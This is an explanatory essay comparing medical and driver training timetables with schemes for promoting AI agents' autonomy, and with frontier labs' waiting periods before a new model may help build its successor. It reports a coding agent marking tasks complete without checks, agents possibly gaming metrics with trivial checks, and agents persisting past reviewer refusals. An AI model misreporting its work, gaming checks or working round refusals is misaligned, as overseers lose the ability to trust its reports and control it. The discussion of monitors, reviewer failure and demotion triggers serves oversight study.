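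The argument against a fixed timetable is that people learn at different speeds. *European society for trauma and emergency surgery member-identified research priorities* points out that surgical trainees with similar exposure to cases progress at different rates, so exposure alone can't guarantee a uniform standard. A fixed number of years will be too short for some trainees and longer than others need.

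Even so, many programmes kept a minimum duration. Some had to, because the European Union's 2005 directive on professional qualifications sets minimum training periods for specialists, including five years for general surgery. Hospitals also depend on trainees to treat patients, and it is hard to plan a rota around people who may qualify at any time. A minimum also gives trainees more chance of seeing rare emergencies. As with a learner's permit, the timetable is then variable in only one direction, because trainees can take longer than the minimum but can't finish sooner, even if they become competent early.

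This also makes it hard to tell what the change in training achieved. We can learn little about timetables by comparing old and new programmes if trainees in both take about the same number of years to finish. Programmes also tend to make several reforms at once. AlKetbi, Nagelkerke and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of adopting a competency-based medical education framework*, followed family medicine trainees in Abu Dhabi who entered between 2008 and 2019. The programme adopted competency-based training together with international accreditation, so either could explain any difference between earlier and later trainees.

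There is much less evidence on harm to patients than on crashes. A supervisor who steps in at the right moment protects the patient from a trainee's mistake, so the hospital's results reflect the team's performance rather than the trainee's. To test the timetables properly, researchers would have to follow doctors into independent practice and compare those who qualified on a fixed date with those who qualified when their assessors judged them ready. Without that comparison, researchers can't show that competence-based promotion made patients safer, or that it shortened training without making doctors less skilled.

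### Supervisors who don't want to fail anyone

Promotion on competence depends on assessors who are willing to fail trainees. Many find this difficult, and medical educators use the term "failure to fail" for when an assessor passes a trainee whose performance isn't good enough. Taylor and Hambridge (2026), in *Assessors' Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students*, reviewed the reasons that assessors of student nurses give, and warned of considerable consequences for the safety of patients and staff. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, studied the problem in specialist training. They surveyed supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australasia about the discomfort that can lead them to withhold bad news.

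The best-known explanations are social. In *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students*, a 2026 survey of 33 teachers in Pakistan, 28 said that students who performed poorly could still pass. Thirteen cited institutional uncertainty, nine social pressure and four pity. The sample was tiny and recruited through WhatsApp groups, and the teachers were reporting their impressions of undergraduates, so the survey doesn't show how many incompetent doctors qualify. Still, 26 of the 33 teachers had failed a student at some point.

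Van Maanen and Schein wrote about anxious newcomers, but here supervisors feel some of the anxiety. If they pass nearly everyone when the usual time is up, an officially competency-based programme runs on a fixed timetable in practice. A further disadvantage is that its records seem to prove competence.

More assessment won't necessarily help. *Lessons learned spanning 17 years of experience* (de Heer, Driessen and colleagues, 2024), a study of three successive Dutch national training plans, lists the burden of assessment and conflicts with practical work on the wards among the criticisms of competency-based training. A busy supervisor with many forms to complete may rate trainees generously just to finish them.

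Driving tests avoid some of this because the examiner is usually a stranger who won't have to work with the candidate afterwards. The supervised hours before the test lack that protection because learners often keep the logbook themselves.

### Time served plus a test

Nearly all the driving research compares longer and shorter minimum periods in systems that also test the driver. It therefore supports adding a waiting period to a test, but doesn't show that a waiting period could replace the test. Medical training programmes that already took years added judgements of competence, but the outcome data aren't good enough to show what those judgements contributed.

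A period on the road and a test seem to catch different problems. A test can reveal a missing skill on the day. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport cites a Queensland study in which drivers who failed a hazard perception test, which checks whether they notice developing dangers, were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. A period on the road can reveal habits that a half-hour test may miss. The ministry also cites a New South Wales evaluation in which a clean record over two years was a better predictor of fewer crashes than an exit test, and the two together predicted best.

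Test results and clean records can predict harm even if requiring them doesn't prevent it, since careful people may meet both requirements anyway. Little is known about the effect of requiring a clean record. In the meta-analysis by Masten and colleagues, crashes among 17-year-olds were 15% lower in the five programmes with this requirement and did not change reliably in the two without it, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Among 16-year-olds, the reductions were almost identical in both groups.

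Letting new drivers take a course in place of part of the waiting period has a poor record. Several Canadian provinces let learners who took driver education move to the next stage early. Where this shortened the wait by three months, it provided no safety benefit, and beginners who had taken the course crashed at least as often as beginners did before graduated licensing. Although the course may have improved their skills in theory, they had less practice.

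New Zealand will abolish its second practical driving test from January 25, 2027, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Driver licensing system*. Drivers under 25 will qualify for a full licence after 12 months on a restricted one, but will have to wait a further six months if they collect any demerit points. The change brings the system close to a fixed timetable, apart from that penalty. One reason for the change is that three in ten new drivers get stuck or progress slowly under the present system, partly because of the cost of tests and test anxiety.

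Papers released by the New Zealand Ministry of Transport (2026) show that in 2022 officials advised keeping the test. They relied on a limited analysis in which drivers who never reached a full licence had higher odds of a fatal or serious crash. That finding can't show whether the test reduces crashes, because people who never take it may differ from those who do in many other ways. The Australasian College of Road Safety (ACRS) objects that the government is removing the test without enough measures to replace it, and considers the new restricted period relatively short. It supports an independent evaluation after three years.

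Such an evaluation would be valuable, but it may not isolate the effect of the change in testing. On the same day, New Zealand will lengthen the learner period for people under 25 from six months to 12, let them avoid the extra six months by completing practice hours or a course, and ban all learner and restricted drivers from drinking any alcohol before driving. If crashes fall, the result could be credited to either the longer wait or the reduced testing.

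## How does an AI agent advance when promotion depends on its record?

In competency-based training, doctors advance when their assessors are satisfied, and some developers now want to promote AI agents the same way. Promotion based on measured performance, or reliability-contingent advancement, is the AI counterpart of a variable timetable.

Proposals of this kind often list evidence without saying how much is enough. For instance, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends recording how often an agent agrees with human decisions and how often people override it, but sets no thresholds because the right ones differ between fields. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a formula, so readers can work out what would happen to a given agent.

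### Four tiers for each skill

Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, give an agent a separate tier for each skill. An agent in an accounts department might pay regular suppliers by itself while a person still checks every letter it drafts about a disputed bill. There are four tiers:

- Pre-L0, observe only. The agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing.
- L0, sandbox. The agent drafts outputs, and a supervisor reviews all of them before any takes effect.
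- L1, draft. The agent's outputs are on their way to being used, but a person must approve each one before it affects anything outside.
- L2, autonomous. The agent acts by itself under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

At L0 and L1, a person sees every output before it has any effect, so the two levels protect the company about equally. Most of the added risk comes with the move to L2.

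The main evidence for promotion is the correction rate, the share of an agent's outputs that a human reviewer had to correct. The system calculates it separately for each "window", a set number of consecutive outputs. To move from L0 to L1, or from L1 to L2, an agent must meet these conditions:

- Its correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- That rate is also at or below a set limit.
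- If the company has a validated automatic scorer, a large enough share of the window's outputs reaches a set score.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows to allow for normal variation. They don't set the size of a window, the limit on corrections or the scorer's pass mark. The earlier step from Pre-L0 to L0 requires only a period of observation and a person's authorization, because an agent that has produced nothing has no correction rate.

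Under this arrangement, a manager can veto an agent's promotion but can't promote an agent early, even one they like. A manager who distrusts an agent can therefore hold it back indefinitely, even if its performance figures are excellent.

### Seven windows of invoices

Suppose the accounts agent is at L0 for paying invoices. Each window contains 50 invoices, and the limit on corrections is 5%. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

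| Window | Invoices corrected | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Can the manager promote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | None | No |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | None | No |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | None | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 20% | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | 14% | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4% | 8% | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 4% | 4% | No |

The agent can't qualify before window 4, because until then there is no earlier window to compare. The rule therefore sets a minimum stay of 200 invoices, like the minimum period on a learner's permit but measured in work done rather than time. A supervisor who spends a minute on each invoice would finish 200 in under three and a half hours, so the minimum could be very short in time.

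The last row is stranger because the agent is exactly as good in window 7 as it was in window 4, but it no longer qualifies because it has stopped improving. If the manager was on holiday during windows 4 to 6, the agent has missed its chance to be promoted.

What happens after a promotion is also unclear. Suppose the manager promotes the agent to L1 after window 4. The formula counts a skill's windows across all tiers, so the agent already qualifies for L2 in window 5, after only 50 invoices at L1. Almost all of the improvement that counts, from 14% to 4%, happened at the lower tier. Restarting the count at each tier would prevent this, but the agent would then need at least four more windows and would have to improve on 4%.

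### Why a flawless agent would never advance

A second agent makes no mistakes, so its correction rate is 0% in both window 1 and window 4. Because the rate can't fall below zero, the agent fails the improvement condition and will keep failing it in every later window. The condition doesn't apply to the first step, so the agent reaches L0, but it stays there unless it makes some mistakes and then makes fewer.

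A very good but imperfect agent would advance by luck. If its true error rate stays at 2%, two windows of 50 invoices will contain the same number of errors about 31% of the time. The rest of the time, each window is equally likely to have fewer errors. The agent therefore meets the improvement condition in about 35% of windows without improving.

The simplest fix is to require that the correction rate be *no higher* than it was three windows earlier, which would let the flawless agent pass. Another option is to drop the condition for any agent that has stayed under the limit for several windows.

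The condition makes some sense for an apprentice. In this design, the system stores each human correction and retrieves it when a similar task comes up, so a falling correction rate shows that the memory is working. It's less clear why learning should be a condition of trust. A company that hires an experienced clerk doesn't require early mistakes followed by improvement. The rule also gives vendors a perverse incentive to deliver agents with obvious, easily corrected faults.

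A correction rate may also fall because the reviewer is catching fewer errors. If the agent makes ten errors in every window, and a tiring reviewer catches all ten in window 1 but only two in window 4, the figures match those in the table. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers and testing them periodically with planted errors, but they don't make a reviewer's score on those tests a condition for promoting the agent.

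### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja also report a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. A Qwen model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model scored them on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step and reflected the expert's way of making decisions. The answers averaged 0.717 out of 1 when the Qwen model could only search a collection of the expert's material, and 0.957 when it also had guidance distilled from that material.

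When the second part of the pilot moved to an unfamiliar topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for giving a realistic next step to 0.770. Switching to a method that combines several draft answers brought the average back to 0.957.

These results measure answer quality, as judged by another model before any person had checked the answers. The pilot has no confidence intervals or significance tests. More importantly, it reports no correction rates or promotions, so it did not test the promotion rule and provides no evidence on whether such rules reduce harm.

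### Proof instead of corrections

A correction rate counts only the mistakes that a reviewer notices. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a measure that relies less on the reviewer, at least for coding agents. When an agent reports that it has finished a task, their system looks for proof from an independent check, such as a software test, run after the agent's last edit.

In 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent, an estimated 23% of the episodes in which the agent changed code ended without a check. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked as complete after editing code, 186 had no check between the edit and the "completed" mark.

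Khan and Kumar K S define five autonomy levels, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended, each with its own evidence requirements. Before an agent may edit code and hand it back without step-by-step approval, for example, every claim of completion must have proof or be labeled as unproven, and the stored records must contain no passwords or similar secrets. At the next level, where several agents build on each other's work, the proposed target is proof for at least 95% of completion claims, compared with the 42% achieved by the agent in the study.

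An agent would qualify by meeting these targets on a standard set of tasks with known answers. This is more like an examination than a period of probation, and a flawless agent could pass on the first attempt. It also suits software that changes often. If the vendor replaced the accounts agent's model in week ten, the new version could take the same examination before doing any real work. A worse score, or worse evidence from real use, would automatically lower the agent's level.

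These gates are only proposals so far. Khan and Kumar K S have neither the set of standard tasks nor the system component that would enforce the levels. Their prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof. An agent trained to meet the target might also learn to run a trivial check after every edit, which would raise its score without making its code safer.

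### When a good record isn't enough

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil in which the agent's record matters much less. Reviewers first assess what the system can technically do, on a scale from C1 to C5. This rating limits how much autonomy it can be allowed, on a matching scale from A1 to A5. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at a given autonomy level is acceptable, given how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

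Under the framework, two systems already in use operate one level below the highest autonomy their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers rated it C4, which would allow it to do open-ended work without step-by-step supervision, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret oil field reports. It is capable of acting under supervision but may only give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

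Zheng and colleagues expect promotion to depend partly on things outside the agent, such as better ways of undoing its mistakes, so a year without errors wouldn't automatically raise either system's level.

There is a good argument for this approach when mistakes are rare and very costly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which otherwise supports promotion based on an agent's record, accepts that an agent can't earn more autonomy for some actions through local experience, because the company will never observe enough cases. But the framework leaves a great deal to the reviewers' judgement. Two careful groups could reach different decisions about the same system, and Zheng and colleagues list such inconsistency as future work.

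| Scheme | What it measures | Who decides on promotion | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Share of outputs that a reviewer corrected, plus an automatic score where one exists | A person, but only once the agent meets the numerical conditions | A correction rate above a set limit, or work too unlike what the agent has seen. Automatic |
| Khan and Kumar K S (not yet built) | Share of completion claims with proof, and the quality of the records | The agent's results on standard tasks, under a policy that people have set | Any measure crossing its threshold, in repeated tests or real use. Automatic |
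| Zheng and colleagues | Technical capability, then the likely harm and whether it is reversible | Risk reviewers | No set threshold. Reviewers can lower the level if conditions change |

### Losing a level

Weber and Taneja let the system demote an agent without waiting for a person, but only a person can restore the lost tier, and the agent must meet all the conditions again. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) has the same asymmetry. Only a human may raise an agent's level for a skill, while a simple automatic program may lower it after a severe decline. This is sensible, since an unnecessary demotion mostly costs time and a late one may cost money or data. (It has an odd result in the Digital Apprentice, where the window that causes a demotion also gives the agent a bad figure to improve on.)

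Detecting the decline is harder because people look only at exceptions at L2 in the Digital Apprentice. If the accounts agent pays 30 wrong invoices out of 1,000 and people notice three, its measured correction rate is 0.3% when its true error rate is 3%. The agent's record therefore tends to look better after promotion, when mistakes matter more. *The Agentic Company OS* includes a level at which the agent acts by itself and a person checks a sample of its work. A random sample of 100 invoices would contain about three errors, enough to suggest the true rate.

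A badly designed trigger can also miss a decline that is clear in the data. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated rule that combines measures of trust, stability and risk into one readiness score. The agent loses a level only if the score falls by more than a set amount in a single interval. If that amount is 0.10 and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20 by 0.05 per interval, the agent keeps its level throughout. Like the Digital Apprentice's improvement condition, this rule depends on the change in a score when it should depend on the score itself. Adding a minimum score would fix this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling an agent's permissions when its reputation score "drops suddenly". That rule would also need a minimum score if nothing else limited a slow decline.

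Sometimes an agent's record stops being relevant even though the agent has made no mistakes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, recommends revoking a promotion when the evidence, the interface or the operating conditions change materially. The agent then returns to "shadow mode", in which it investigates real incidents but can't change anything. A new payment system could be a reason to return the accounts agent to shadow mode, even after a perfect year with the old system.

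### Users who stop approving

The schemes above are mostly proposals. In widely used coding agents, the user often decides how much the agent may do, without a formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default but could choose to approve all actions automatically.

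People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some interruptions aren't safety checks. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue on their own.

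Claude's record may have contributed to the change. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But users' habits seem to matter at least as much. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and Anthropic points out that they didn't jump when it released better models. Some users may have taken a while to change a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who dislike delegating to an agent may give up earlier.

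The user's skill also affects how much freedom an agent gets, even when the agent's abilities are the same. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated each user's understanding of the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about 12. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the people. Among sessions with similar tasks, similar occupations and the same model family, each step up the scale was still associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

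*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at the software company started in a mode where they had to confirm every file edit and command, then gradually switched to an autonomous mode as their confidence grew. That confidence may have come from the agent's good record, but developers didn't have to calculate a correction rate before switching. Similarly, Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the help page for the agent in Android Studio, tells users to pick "Allow" for one-off tasks and "Always allow" for "trusted, repeated workflows". Users decide which workflows to trust and can grant the lasting permission with one click. In Antigravity, Google's platform for running several agents, users choose the security settings separately for each project.

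### Permission rules that users write themselves

Users can also promote an agent by writing a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Such a rule may allow much more than the user intended. A developer who is tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts with "python", but a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system). It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs that allow nearly as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share with such rules was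 growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

OpenAI found the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python". Others switched to a mode with no enforced limits. Trębacz and colleagues attribute this to frustration with default settings that stopped the agent even for routine network requests.

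Users' annoyance at permission prompts is a poor basis for promoting an agent, because it grows with the number of prompts and not with the quality of the agent's work. An agent that asks permission 100 times a day may get blanket permission sooner than one that asks twice, even if the first agent is less reliable.

### The default that changed on August 14

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate AI model, instead of the user, checks actions that could do real damage. It blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that affect things outside the user's environment. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option. On August 7, 2026, it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users could still choose another mode, and anyone who had set a different default kept it.

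For subscribers, this was close to a fixed timetable, because everyone on those plans had the same date and could know it a week in advance. The change didn't depend on how the agent had behaved for them, so a user whose agent had deleted important files in July got the same new default as one who had never had a problem.

For Anthropic, the date was the end of a variable timetable. The company spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The tests included simulated attacks and an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own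 mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The standard was an average user, who may not have been a very demanding reviewer, since users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the mode was still optional, reports that the checking model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had wanted. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully. It later strengthened the checker but still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

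The new default therefore promoted agents whose users had read every prompt, since those agents could now do more before a person stepped in. It demoted agents whose users had allowed all Python commands, because auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

In this case the agent advanced because Anthropic, its developer and vendor, decided that it should. Anthropic trained the agent, ran or commissioned the tests, chose the passing standard and set the date. It also had a commercial interest in the result, and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. None of this shows that the decision was wrong, but the arrangement is like a recruit's sponsor deciding when probation ends. Large organizations on the Enterprise plan had somewhat more independence. Auto mode remained optional for them at first so that administrators could review the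 change, and administrators can turn it off entirely.

### A new reviewer or a promotion?

OpenAI released a similar system in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask to go beyond those limits, and in Auto-review mode a second agent answers instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

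Autonomy levels depend on when a person must step in, and by that measure Auto-review is a large promotion. In one illustration from OpenAI's internal use, an agent took 10,000 actions, 720 of which went outside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Under Auto-review, a second agent reviewed those actions, approving 713 and refusing seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached the user.

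Users or their employers turn this setting on, and the agent doesn't have to earn it. At OpenAI, administrators set limits that staff can't override, such as requiring the sandbox, and within these limits a user can approve a type of action for a whole session (OpenAI, 2026). The agent therefore advances partly through the organization's policy and partly through the user's approval.

The company behind the code editor Cursor went further with its own automatic reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report testing it on 6,122 examples from internal work and on invented dangerous cases, then making it the default for new users. Existing users have to switch it on. This reverses the usual order of probation, since people with no experience of the agent now give it more autonomy by default than people who may have used it for months. That is defensible if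 the tests are a better guide than any one user's experience, and new users are probably the least able to judge an approval prompt. Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

These products have a temporary form of demotion. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn. These limits can stop an agent that keeps trying to get round a refusal. But the count restarts with each session or turn, so an agent that reached the limit can start the next one with the same autonomy as before.

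### Where the record does decide

Customer support offers a closer match to advancement based on reliability. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that begins by suggesting actions to human staff. Their responses train a second model, the critic, which scores each action the agent proposes. The agent acts alone only when the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise hands over to a person.

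The developers set the threshold so that the agent's critical actions are correct as often as the business requires. Suppose a company wants 98% of automatic refunds to be correct. If refunds scoring above 0.9 meet that standard and lower-scoring ones don't, the agent handles those above 0.9 and staff handle the rest. As the agent improves, more of its proposed refunds should reach the threshold, so its autonomy grows without a formal promotion.

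The agent's autonomy can also shrink for one kind of request at a time. If results get worse for cancelled orders, for example, the system stops automating those requests and goes back to making suggestions, which gives it new human decisions to learn from. Unlike the limits in Claude Code and Codex, this demotion lasts beyond a single session.

Customer support may be unusually well suited to this method because the same kinds of request recur, and when staff handle one, their decision can be compared with the agent's. A coding agent's tasks vary more, and an error may stay hidden for months. That could be one reason coding products rely on a general reviewer and a default setting, though a stronger reason is probably that developers want to interrupt users less often.

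## Where do fixed waiting periods apply to AI, and what do they achieve?

A waiting period fixes the time and requires no particular result, whereas promotion on a record has no set date and depends on good enough evidence. The clearest example of a waiting period so far concerns AI models that help build the next generation of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced it on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

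### Fourteen days before a model may help build its successor

Anthropic has committed that whenever it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the commitment in full. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

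The wait is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models, which then improve the one after that. Amodei uses the term for activities ranging from routine jobs that AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code that filters training data, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may be possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he had argued more generally that slowing down would let risk prevention keep up with the models' capabilities.

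Amodei also wants a law requiring a longer wait for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could increase it substantially.

Anthropic's commitment rules out only using the new model for research aimed at better models. During the 14 days, staff can still test it, use it for safety research or give it work unrelated to building AI. They can also continue capabilities research with older models. Some work will be hard to classify, such as using the new model to speed up software that both serves customers and runs researchers' training experiments. The commitment's two sentences also don't define when training ends, and developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run.

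On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main aims were to gain time to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. It postpones the start of training for one model, while the 14-day wait begins after training and applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic would extend the delay if the work needed more time, so it is closer to a variable timetable with a six-week minimum.

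### Research continues with the older model

Häggström calculates that such waits would cause a total delay of 84 days (six waits of 14 days). This assumes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach the point where it can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each wait. Häggström chose these assumptions to favour the wait, and the second is unrealistic because researchers could still use the previous model.

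Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how quickly AI might advance once it does much of the work of AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are fairly short because the best AI already in use is only slightly behind the one that is waiting.

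A simplified example, which is not Gould and Bostock's own calculation, shows how this works. A company needs 180 days to build its next AI model with the help of model A. Model B makes research 1.5 times as fast, so the job would take 120 days with B. If the company must wait 60 days before using B, it spends those 60 days working with A, then uses B to do the remaining 120 days' worth of work in 80 days. The job takes 140 days in total, 20 days longer than if the company had used B from the start.

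If B tripled the speed of research, the job would take 60 days without the wait and 100 with it, a loss of 40 days. So a wait slows research more when each model is much better than the last. It also has more effect when new models arrive quickly, since with a new model every 20 days, a 60-day wait would keep research about three models behind. This fits Amodei's description of the wait, which Gould and Bostock quote, as "a control rod" that stops the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control.

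Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the table, the first two columns of delays are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
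| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | No estimate |

The two sets of results are similar, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Those for the 14-day wait assume it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

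The assumption about incremental improvements matters because Amodei's proposed law covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release ten versions, each 3% better than the last on some measure, and argue that none was a significant advance. The tenth would be 34% better than the starting point, and the company would never have had to wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on November 11, proposes avoiding this problem by comparing each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with the last model that completed its wait. Small improvements would then add up until the wait applied.

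The six-week delay to pretraining is three times as long as the 14-day wait but gains much less time. Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Are a few extra months enough?

Amodei argued in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By comparison, 126 days is about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain a year, and leave open whether a year would be enough.

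Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would make them longer. Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

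Häggström accepts that three more months of life would be better than none, but mainly objects that Anthropic could instead stop trying to build something that might kill everyone. Häggström also criticizes Amodei for recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopting only 14 unless competitors are guaranteed to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

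The obvious defence is that a company waiting alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. This assumes that Anthropic is careful enough for its lead to be worth protecting, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, doubts that it is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate", and argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't try to show, that good practice can make the risks very small. If it can't, a few more weeks of good practice won't help much.

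The 14 days are easier to justify as a trial. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method. The first few waits should show which research teams depend on the newest model and which tasks are hard to classify. That would be useful to know before a law imposes a wait five times as long.

Other measures might slow AI research more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its computing power that a company can use for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI progress by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland (2026) rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods have more long-term benefits.

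### What can anyone learn in 14 days?

A waiting period for AI models may only postpone harm, as a longer learner's permit may. If Anthropic uses a model on day 15 exactly as it would have on day 1, the wait limited exposure for two weeks and may have changed nothing else.

Any further benefit must come from what people do during the wait. Testers can look for faults, and engineers can improve the monitoring or restrict the model's access to other systems. The wait gives them time for this work, but it yields no evidence about the model unless someone examines the model.

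Anthropic's two sentences don't require testing during the 14 days. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would also test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

Even with those requirements, 14 days is short, as it includes only ten business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A 60-day period includes about 43 business days.

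The same source describes how METR, an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its public release in 2025. METR got access on July 10 and shared preliminary results on August 1. A 14-day wait starting on July 10 would have ended on July 24, eight days before those results. Developers can save some time by testing checkpoints before training ends, but a late checkpoint may not behave exactly like the final model.

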